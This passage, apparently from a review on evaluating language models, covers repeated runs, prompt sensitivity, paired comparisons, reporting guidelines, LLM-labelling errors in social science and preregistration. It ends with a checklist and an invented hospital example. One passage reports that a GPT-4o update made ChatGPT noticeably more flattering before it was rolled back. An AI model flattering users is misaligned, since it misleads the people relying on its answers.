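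Reruns matter more when the result for each item is important, not just the average. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests, with 20 runs per request at various temperatures. A single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. Many of those errors would cancel out in an average refusal rate, but not in a decision about one dangerous request.

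No fixed number of runs suits every study. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends choosing the number based on the precision required and the cost of a run, instead of a rule such as "always run the benchmark 100 times". *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts adding runs until the summary figures stabilize.

### Comparing models on the same items

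When two models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores. An analysis that treats the scores as independent ignores this and overstates the uncertainty of the gap. Suppose model A gets 140 of 200 items right and model B gets 150:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 136 | 4 |
| A wrong | 14 | 46 |

If two separate sets of 200 items had produced these scores, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be 4.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A paired analysis uses the difference on each item, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. McNemar's test, which the software-engineering guidelines recommend for right-or-wrong results, uses only the 18 items on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time.

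To compare two models over several prompts or runs, researchers should first average each model's scores on each item, then compare those averages item by item. For a test with 200 items, the sample size is still 200, even if each model has given 2,000 answers. Both models also need the same prompts, so that if a prompt lowers both scores equally, its effect cancels out.

Testing more items does not remove the effect of a prompt that favours one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about LLM judges. If a judge favours one system, a longer test only measures that preference more precisely, and the remedy is to add judges. The paper estimates the smallest gap a test can reliably detect as 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ is the error in each system's score that can affect the ranking. If σ is 2 points, gaps below about 5.5 points are uncertain.

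### Estimating a hundred prompts from a few answers

Running 100 templates on all of the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions takes about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates the scores from about 2% of those answers, the same number needed to run two templates in full.

The method first picks pairs of templates and questions at random, while keeping the number of answers per template and per question roughly equal. It then fits a model from educational testing. In the simplest version, each template i has a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a right answer is

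P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Because every answer helps to estimate both a template's quality and a question's difficulty, the method can predict results for untested combinations. A template's estimated score combines its actual results with these predictions. Suppose a template is tested on 2 of 100 questions and both answers are correct. If the predicted average for the other 98 is 0.68, its estimated score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.68 = 0.69.

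Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user who knows nothing about prompting. They tested the method on data for which all the answers were known. Its estimates were clearly better than those from averaging each template's few marks, and adding information about the templates' text improved them further. The median was easy to estimate, but the extremes needed more answers.

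In this model, a better template is better on every question, but Sadrieh found that different templates often fail on different questions. This mismatch matters less for estimating the median than for identifying the best template or predicting a particular answer.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU under all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores changed little between templates, and Llama-3-70B came first under every one. Within a single subject, most models scored around 10 points higher under their best template than under their worst. Much of that gap may come from the small number of questions, about 250 per subject. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong at random from template to template, 100 equally good templates would still show a gap of about 7 points.

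### A recipe for the number of prompts

In *RELIABLEEVAL*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose using enough prompts for the average score to fall within 1 point of the average over all equivalent prompts, with 90% confidence. To find that number, they run a reference model under 100 random prompts, draw many smaller sets from the 100, and find the smallest size at which nearly every set comes close enough to the full average. The other models then need only that many prompts.

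For a rough estimate without a reference run, one can assume normally distributed errors:

K = (1.645 × standard deviation in points)²

With a standard deviation of 3 points, a margin of 1 point requires 25 prompts, while ten prompts would give a margin of 1.6 points. In the MMLU results of Lior and colleagues, the standard deviation ranged from under 1 point to 5.6 points across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By this formula, the model with the lowest standard deviation needs at most two prompts and the one with the highest needs about 84. Lior and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B could replace Llama-3.3-70B as the reference model, since it needed at least as many prompts.

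Their definition also requires the variance to be accurate to within 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points. This condition has almost no effect, because the largest variance in their results was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would have met it. The 1-point margin also leaves out item error. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so at 40% accuracy the item error alone is about 3.5 points when generalising to other science questions.

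### Repeatability and reproducibility in medicine

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the meaning of a model's whole reply stays the same across repeated runs and different prompts. A right-or-wrong mark leaves out most of what a doctor would read in the reply. The study used 518 US medical licensing questions, rewritten to require a free answer, and 90 cases from a network for patients with undiagnosed diseases. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.2-1B answered each case 100 times under each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 replies.

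The prompts asked for different kinds of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating probabilities as evidence comes in. They are therefore examples of prompt engineering, and the study doesn't measure sensitivity to harmless rewording. Its four scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means steadier:

- **Semantic repeatability** compares the meaning of replies to the same prompt. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the score is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of replies.
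- **Internal repeatability** is based on how undecided the model is at each token. It equals 1 − H/log₂ k, where H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities and k is the number of tokens the model may choose from, here 30. An average entropy of 1 bit gives 0.80.
- **Semantic reproducibility** averages the lists of numbers for each prompt and compares the averages across prompts.
- **Internal reproducibility** compares the average entropy across prompts.

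Scores varied less for the rare-disease cases than for the licensing questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases allow less variation in the model's replies, or that the model relied on general reasoning because these private cases were not in its training data. The cases are also longer and more detailed, so replies may look alike partly because they repeat the same details. GPT-4's replies were most consistent in meaning when the prompt asked for reasoning with probabilities.

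Llama-3.2-1B, by far the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. This doesn't make its diagnoses trustworthy, because a weak model can give much the same generic reply whatever the prompt. The internal scores can also mislead. If GPT-4 put all its probability on meningitis under one prompt and on migraine under another, its entropy would be zero for both prompts and its internal reproducibility would be a perfect 1. A doctor would care most about the share of runs that name the same diagnosis, which none of the four scores measures.

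On the licensing questions, the consistency of GPT-4's answers was mostly unrelated to their accuracy. The exception was the prompt for intuitive reasoning, where internal repeatability was higher for the cases GPT-4 answered correctly. The accuracy labels came from doctors' reviews of GPT-4's replies in an earlier study, not from the 100 new runs, and this mismatch may have hidden a real relationship.

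### Spending a limited budget

The number of model calls is items × prompts × runs, so 200 items, ten prompts and three runs take 6,000 calls per model. Lior and colleagues spent between $60 and $420 on each of their five models, with the most spent on Llama-3.3-70B, their reference model.

A small pilot can show how to divide the budget between questions, prompts and repeated runs. In Messing's analysis of MMLU scores, differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance and differences between prompts explained 2.7%. Following the pilot meant adding questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and only then adding prompts. Spending the budget on three runs of each question instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

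When an LLM judge marks the answers, money may be better spent on more judges than on more prompts or runs. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance and the prompt's wording less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with three judges, five prompts and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

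Researchers who want only the average score can give each item its own randomly chosen prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models to save money. In the worked example, the error from 200 calls is 4.4 points with a single prompt and about 3.2 with a random prompt for each item. However, researchers can't use this design to measure how much the score varies between prompts or to find the best prompt. When comparing models, they must also pair each item with the same prompt for every model.

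### Do machine-written paraphrases resemble what people type?

Most studies of many prompts rely on paraphrases written by a language model, which tend to be fluent and complete, whereas people write fragments, misspell words and leave out facts. A larger random sample of machine paraphrases gives a more precise estimate of the average result across such paraphrases, but it doesn't make the sample more like real use.

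Mizrahi and colleagues tested part of this objection using 7 to 12 human-written instructions for each of 14 tasks. Model rankings also differed between these instructions, with Kendall's W from 0.32 on one task to 0.91 on another, so sensitivity to wording isn't a product of machine paraphrasing. But researchers wrote these instructions for an earlier study, and they may be no more like the public's messages than machine paraphrases are.

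People use some wordings far more than others, so even a complete list of real prompts would need weights. Lior and colleagues instead treat all equivalent prompts as equally likely. Suppose 90% of users type a short prompt on which a model scores 60%, and 10% type a careful one on which it scores 80%. The average score across users is 62%, but weighting the two prompts equally gives 70%.

Whether machine paraphrases are an adequate sample of prompts depends on the claim. They are reasonable for testing whether a published ranking would hold with another researcher's template, since researchers' templates are also fluent and complete. To predict how well a product will serve the public, researchers would do better to sample real messages, with users' consent, in proportion to how often people send them.

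## What must be reported so that others can check a result?

Even a study with enough prompts, items and runs is hard to check if its authors don't publish what others would need to repeat it. Reviews of published work show that researchers often describe the prompt but omit the model's settings, or never run the same prompt a second time.

### What studies leave out

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on treatment for cancer patients. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patient cases. Nearly all the studies compared a model's recommendations with a board's decisions.

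| What the authors did | Studies out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Published the prompts, or enough detail to repeat them | 23 |
| Repeated identical queries to test consistency | 9 |
| Hid from the assessors which recommendations came from the model | 8 |
| Fully reported settings such as temperature | 3 |

The count of 23 is probably too high, because a study can give "enough detail" without giving the exact text of its prompt. In the results described earlier, spacing and punctuation changed the scores of several small models, and few authors would think to mention either when summarizing a prompt. The other 28 studies reported only some of their settings.

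These gaps make the results hard to interpret. Agreement between models and boards on breast cancer ranged from 16% to 94%. Konzmann and colleagues attribute the range to newer models, better prompts and differences in rigour, but acknowledge that unreported settings may explain some of the apparent benefit of better prompts.

Repeated queries could also have changed some conclusions. In one of the reviewed studies, Liao and colleagues repeated their queries to ChatGPT about 362 breast cancer patients, and only 32% of the responses were fully consistent. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Readers of the 22 studies that didn't repeat queries can't tell how consistent the model was.

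The counts are somewhat uncertain. The reviewers devised their own rating scheme, which nobody has validated externally, and one reviewer made the ratings and another verified them.

#### Leaderboards and company reports

Reporting outside medicine looks even less complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions. For each combination of model, test and measure, it checked whether the record gave the temperature and the maximum reply length. For tests of agents, it also checked for the agent's plan and its limits.

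At least one of these fields was empty in 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and maximum length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of a model and a test, the database had results from both the model's developer and an outside group. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The audit checks what was entered in a database, so a setting reported only in a paper's appendix may count as missing. An empty temperature field isn't always an omission either, because many recent models don't let users set the temperature. But the audit was also lenient in one important way, because the prompt isn't a required field and a result could pass without reporting any of it.

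Outsiders seldom have a second result to compare with, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance could explain some of these gaps, especially on small tests. Different prompts could explain others, but nobody can check this from records that omit the prompts.

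### Why the prompt text is not enough

If a researcher publishes the exact prompt they used and another sends it to the same model a year later, the score may differ even if neither made a mistake.

#### The model may have changed

Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" that week could have used three different systems. Readers could detect this if the paper gave the date of each query, but not if it gave only the month.

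A company may also withdraw a model altogether. After that, nobody can repeat the experiment, however well the paper describes it. Other researchers can still check the marking and the statistics if they have the model's replies, so publishing the replies matters most for models that may soon be withdrawn.

Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem if researchers keep a copy and run it themselves. Many researchers instead pay a company to run an open model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that different companies may run the same model differently, for example by allowing different lengths of text or storing the model's parameters less precisely. In the medical tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, that precision affected how stable a model's answers were.

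The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It completed this document, its first guidance on best practice, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to compare a small early run with published scores and to investigate any large difference. Such a difference may mean that a provider is running the model badly.

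#### Temperature 0 does not settle the matter

Outputs still vary at a temperature of 0, as the International Network also warns, but some authors report this setting as if it made repeated runs unnecessary. Authors can find out how much the outputs vary only by rerunning at least part of the test.

Other settings now matter as much as temperature. A paper on a reasoning model should give the level of reasoning effort and the token limit. If the provider fixes the temperature, authors can simply say so.

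#### Chat products add their own text

People who use a chat product see only part of the prompt. The company puts a system prompt before the conversation, and the product may add the date, stored facts about the user or search results. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024 and notes that they don't apply to its API, which other programs use to access the model. A researcher who types a question into the app therefore gives the model a different prompt from one who sends the same question through the API.

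Authors need to report how they accessed the model as well as what they typed. If the system prompt is secret, they can't publish it, but they can say that the model received one. A study of a chat product may still be appropriate if patients use that product, but the result applies to the product on the dates of the study, not to the underlying model in general.

#### Programs mark the same reply differently

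Two groups can also receive identical replies and publish different scores. In the customer-service test above, Qwen3.5-4B fell from an excellent score to a poor one when Yano and colleagues counted technical errors as failures. Readers can't tell from a sentence such as "we extracted the final answer automatically" how technical errors were handled.

The International Network recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, the LLM judge's records and the exact version of the code. Another researcher can then rescore the saved outputs under a new rule without calling the model again, which is often the cheapest way to test whether a surprising result comes from the model or from the scoring.

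### What the guidelines require

Medical researchers have several guidelines for reporting studies of language models. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), extends an older guideline for prediction models and covers many medical uses of these models. CHART, by the CHART Collaborative (2025), covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. MI-CLEAR-LLM, by Park, Suh and colleagues (2024), is a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy. The table compares their main items on prompts and repetition with those of the international guidance, which covers automated tests of ability in any field.

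| | The prompt | Settings and repetition |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | How the authors designed and selected prompts, and which data they used to develop them | Settings such as temperature and seed; consistency of outputs |
| CHART | The prompts, their sources and the people who developed them | Model version; dates and places of queries; whether each prompt had its own chat; all replies |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | The exact wording, and how the authors tested and refined it | How the authors handled randomness, including the number of attempts |
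| International Network | Every revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results | Settings, provider, code version, number of trials and full records |

The three medical guidelines and the international guidance all cover how authors arrived at the prompt, but the international guidance requires more detail. Under the medical guidelines, authors could write that they "refined the prompt iteratively" without saying how many versions they tried. Under the international guidance, evaluators should record what they changed each time, why they changed it and what happened to the score, as well as the settings they rejected.

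None of the four guidelines requires scores under several prompts with the same meaning, partly because reporting guidelines are meant to make authors describe what they did and can't easily require an additional experiment. They could, however, require authors to state how many equivalent wordings they tested. If an author reported only one, readers would know that the study contains no estimate of prompt sensitivity.

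The international guidance also recommends developing prompts on items that are not used for the final score. It suggests two to five items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It notes that the number of tuning items usually matters more than these percentages. On a test of 200 items, this split would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score and make it much less precise. Authors should therefore report the size of each set, not just that they split the data.

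#### The American draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. The international guidance, completed in July, still linked to that draft.

The draft comes closer than the other documents to addressing how results vary across prompts. It discusses sensitivity analyses and cautions that the statistics may not account for factors such as prompt format. It also covers repeated trials, results for individual items and the release of transcripts, which it treats as an emerging practice.

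Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft doesn't go far enough. The draft presents the number of trials as a choice between cost and uncertainty, but the comment argues that repeated runs are also the only way to tell whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. This matters because a company can plan around failures only if they are consistent. The comment recommends that evaluators rerun tasks, reword the instructions and report how much performance changes.

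They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs per task. Agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts but failed or acted differently when an instruction was reworded. The researchers are recommending their own method and call the findings preliminary. Still, their proposal would fill the largest gap in the four guidelines above, and for a test that runs automatically, following it would mainly take computing time.

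#### Do authors comply?

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) checked 159 studies from leading medical journals in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications Published in Leading Medical Journals According to the MI-CLEAR-LLM Checklist*. About half gave the exact wording of the prompts, and 15% clearly explained how they had handled randomness. These studies appeared before the checklist, so the figures are a baseline for reporting without it.

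The audit by Reuel and colleagues doesn't measure compliance with a guideline either. To find out whether guidelines help, someone would have to compare similar papers from before and after a journal began to enforce one. Even then, completed forms could overstate the improvement, because an author can tick "prompt provided" after pasting in the question without the system prompt. The item will look satisfied until somebody tries to repeat the study.

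### Undisclosed prompt trials

A result is hard to repeat if the paper leaves out a setting. If the paper also omits prompts that gave other answers, the result can be misleading, because readers don't know that the authors had several results to choose from.

Social scientists increasingly use LLMs to label texts and then run a statistical test on the labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour's. The model labels every sentence, and a regression tests whether the share of right-wing sentences differs between the parties. If the researcher tries five prompts, they get five sets of labels and five p-values. If the paper reports only one of these results, readers can't tell whether the researcher tried other prompts.

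Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result, intentionally or not, from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. It resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but the choices in LLM hacking change the data before the analysis begins. A researcher can also combine the two.

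#### The experiment

Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as judging whether a post is polite or whether a news story is false. They used 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, with five to seven plausible prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels, which they used to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels for the same texts.

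Their overall measure of risk gives equal weight to cases where the human labels show a difference and cases where they don't:

risk = (false positives + false negatives + effects in the wrong direction) / 2

Each term is a rate among the hypotheses to which it applies. The largest models had a risk of about 31% and the smallest about 50%. A researcher who ignored the texts and picked "no difference" half the time and each direction a quarter of the time would have a risk of (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%. The best models of that time were much better than guessing, but nearly a third of their conclusions were wrong on this balanced measure.

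These errors need no bad intentions. The researchers then asked how often somebody who wanted a particular wrong answer could find a model and prompt that produced it:

| Wrong conclusion | Hypotheses for which it was possible |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

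#### What the numbers mean for prompts

The paper's abstract says that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make virtually anything look significant. The 94.4% figure doesn't establish that, because it lets the cheat choose among all 18 models as well as the prompts. With five prompts, that is 90 combinations per task. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one of them would give a false positive 99% of the time:

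1 − 0.95⁹⁰ = 0.99

The combinations all label the same texts, so they aren't independent and this comparison is only rough. It still shows why an unreported search is dangerous even when each method in it is respectable. The corresponding figure for five independent tries is 23%, already far above the 5% that readers assume.

The significance cutoff of 0.05 also affects the error rates. If human labels gave a p-value of 0.06, the study counted the hypothesis as having no real difference, so it counted a model whose labels gave 0.04 as wrong. Error rates approached 70% for p-values near 0.05. A reader should worry more about a p-value of 0.04 from model-made labels than about a very large difference between groups.

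The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's labelling performance. Careful prompt writing therefore offers an honest researcher little protection. A dishonest researcher could still cheat by choosing between prompts. If one prompt gives wrong conclusions on some hypotheses and another prompt on others, neither is riskier on average, but the researcher can pick whichever gives the conclusion they want. Sadrieh similarly found that different templates failed on different questions.

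Human labels protect better against false positives. With only 100 human labels and none from a model, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a small human sample misses many real differences, and the overall risk of error was still about 20% with 1,000 human labels. Researchers would therefore face part of the 31% risk found for large models even if they relied on a modest number of human labels instead.

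The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably label more accurately. Better labels would leave an author fewer wrong conclusions to choose from, but a reader still could not tell from them how many prompts the author had tried.

### Can researchers register a prompt in advance?

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. They also recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt that the researchers tested. The International Network considers preregistration best practice. It wants evaluators to agree on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start using the model.

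In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 tests. The field is part of the new reporting format, so the empty fields don't prove that nobody had registered a plan. But a reader who relies on these records has no plan to compare any result with.

Prompts are hard to plan in advance because researchers often learn from the first replies that an instruction is ambiguous or that the model answers in an unexpected format. If Nalbandyan and colleagues had registered only their prompt that demanded "only a single letter", following that plan would have taught them little about what the models could do.

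Researchers can register the procedure for finding the prompt instead of its wording: which items they will use for development, how many prompts they will try on each model and how they will choose among them. They can then explore freely on the development items. Before they run the final test, they add the chosen prompt to the registration and stop changing it. If a provider updates the model in the meantime, they report the change and, if necessary, develop the prompt again.

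Registration can't prove that nobody tried the test items beforehand, because many tests are public, a trial takes seconds, and outsiders can't see a researcher's account with a model provider. Having someone else keep the final items secret until the prompt is fixed gives stronger protection. This takes more organisation, so it suits a contest or a hospital purchase better than a student project.

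Registering a plan is worth the trouble when a paper claims that one model is better than another, or that a model is good enough for a particular job, because a lucky choice of prompt could then harm the authors and their readers most. When researchers are looking for ways to use a new model, a log of the prompts they tried and a clear statement that the work is exploratory are usually enough.

### A checklist and an example

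Other researchers have a fair chance of checking a result if the paper includes the following items, most of which can go in a supplementary file.

- Give the exact version of the model, the provider, the dates of the runs and whether you used an app or an API.
- Publish the full prompt as a file, with its system prompt, solved examples, spaces and line breaks, and show one complete item as the model received it.
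- State the temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and tools, and say which of these the provider controls.
- Publish the marking program or the LLM judge's prompt, and state how you counted refusals and unreadable replies.
- State how many prompts you tried for each model, on which items, and how you chose among them.
- Report the scores for several equivalent prompts and for repeated runs, or state that you tested only one.
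- Publish the replies and marks for each item, unless privacy or safety prevents it.

The following example is invented. A hospital tests whether two models, Q and R, can sort referral letters into urgent and non-urgent. A poor report might contain only this sentence:

> Model Q classified 91% of referral letters correctly and outperformed Model R, which classified 86% correctly.

A proper report of the same result might read:

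> We tested Model Q (version of 14 September 2026) and Model R (version of 2 August 2026) through their providers' APIs from 5 to 7 October 2026, without a system prompt. Both providers fix the temperature. We used medium reasoning effort and a limit of 4,000 tokens. For each model, we tried 14 prompts on 200 development letters and kept the most accurate. We registered these two prompts before running them three times on 400 other letters, which two consultants had already classified. Model Q averaged 91.0% (runs: 90.5% to 91.5%) and Model R 86.0% (85.5% to 86.5%), a difference of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.8). Calling every letter non-urgent would have scored 72%. We counted unreadable replies as wrong (4 of 1,200 from Q and 9 of 1,200 from R). We then ran ten rewordings of each chosen prompt, which both consultants had checked for meaning. Across these, Q averaged 88.2%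 (range 84.5% to 91.0%) and R 86.5% (85.0% to 88.0%), a difference of 1.7 points (−1.2 to 4.6). The supplement contains all the prompts we tried, their development scores, the marking program and every reply with the patients' details removed.

The single sentence would suggest that the hospital should choose Model Q. The full paragraph supports that choice if the hospital will build the tuned prompt into its software. If staff will write their own instructions, the evidence doesn't show which model would do better.
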